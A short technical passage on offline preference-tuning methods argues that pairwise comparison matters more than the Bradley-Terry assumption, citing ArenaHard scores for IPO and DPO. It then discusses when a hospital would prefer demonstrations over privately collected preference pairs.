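Avoiding the Bradley-Terry assumption has brought no clear benefit. IPO drops the assumption but still compares pairs, and it scored 19.1 on ArenaHard, against 19.0 for DPO. The pointwise losses that dropped both the assumption and the pairs did worse. For these offline methods, comparing two responses to the same prompt seems to matter more than the formula linking that comparison to a reward. A discriminator reward is still useful to a developer who has no comparisons, but its advantage is that it needs less data rather than that it rests on a better assumption.

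A hospital could also keep its data private while collecting preference pairs, by having its own doctors compare two responses from a model running on its own computers. Demonstrations have an advantage over preference pairs only if the hospital already has demonstrations and its staff have no time to judge anything new.
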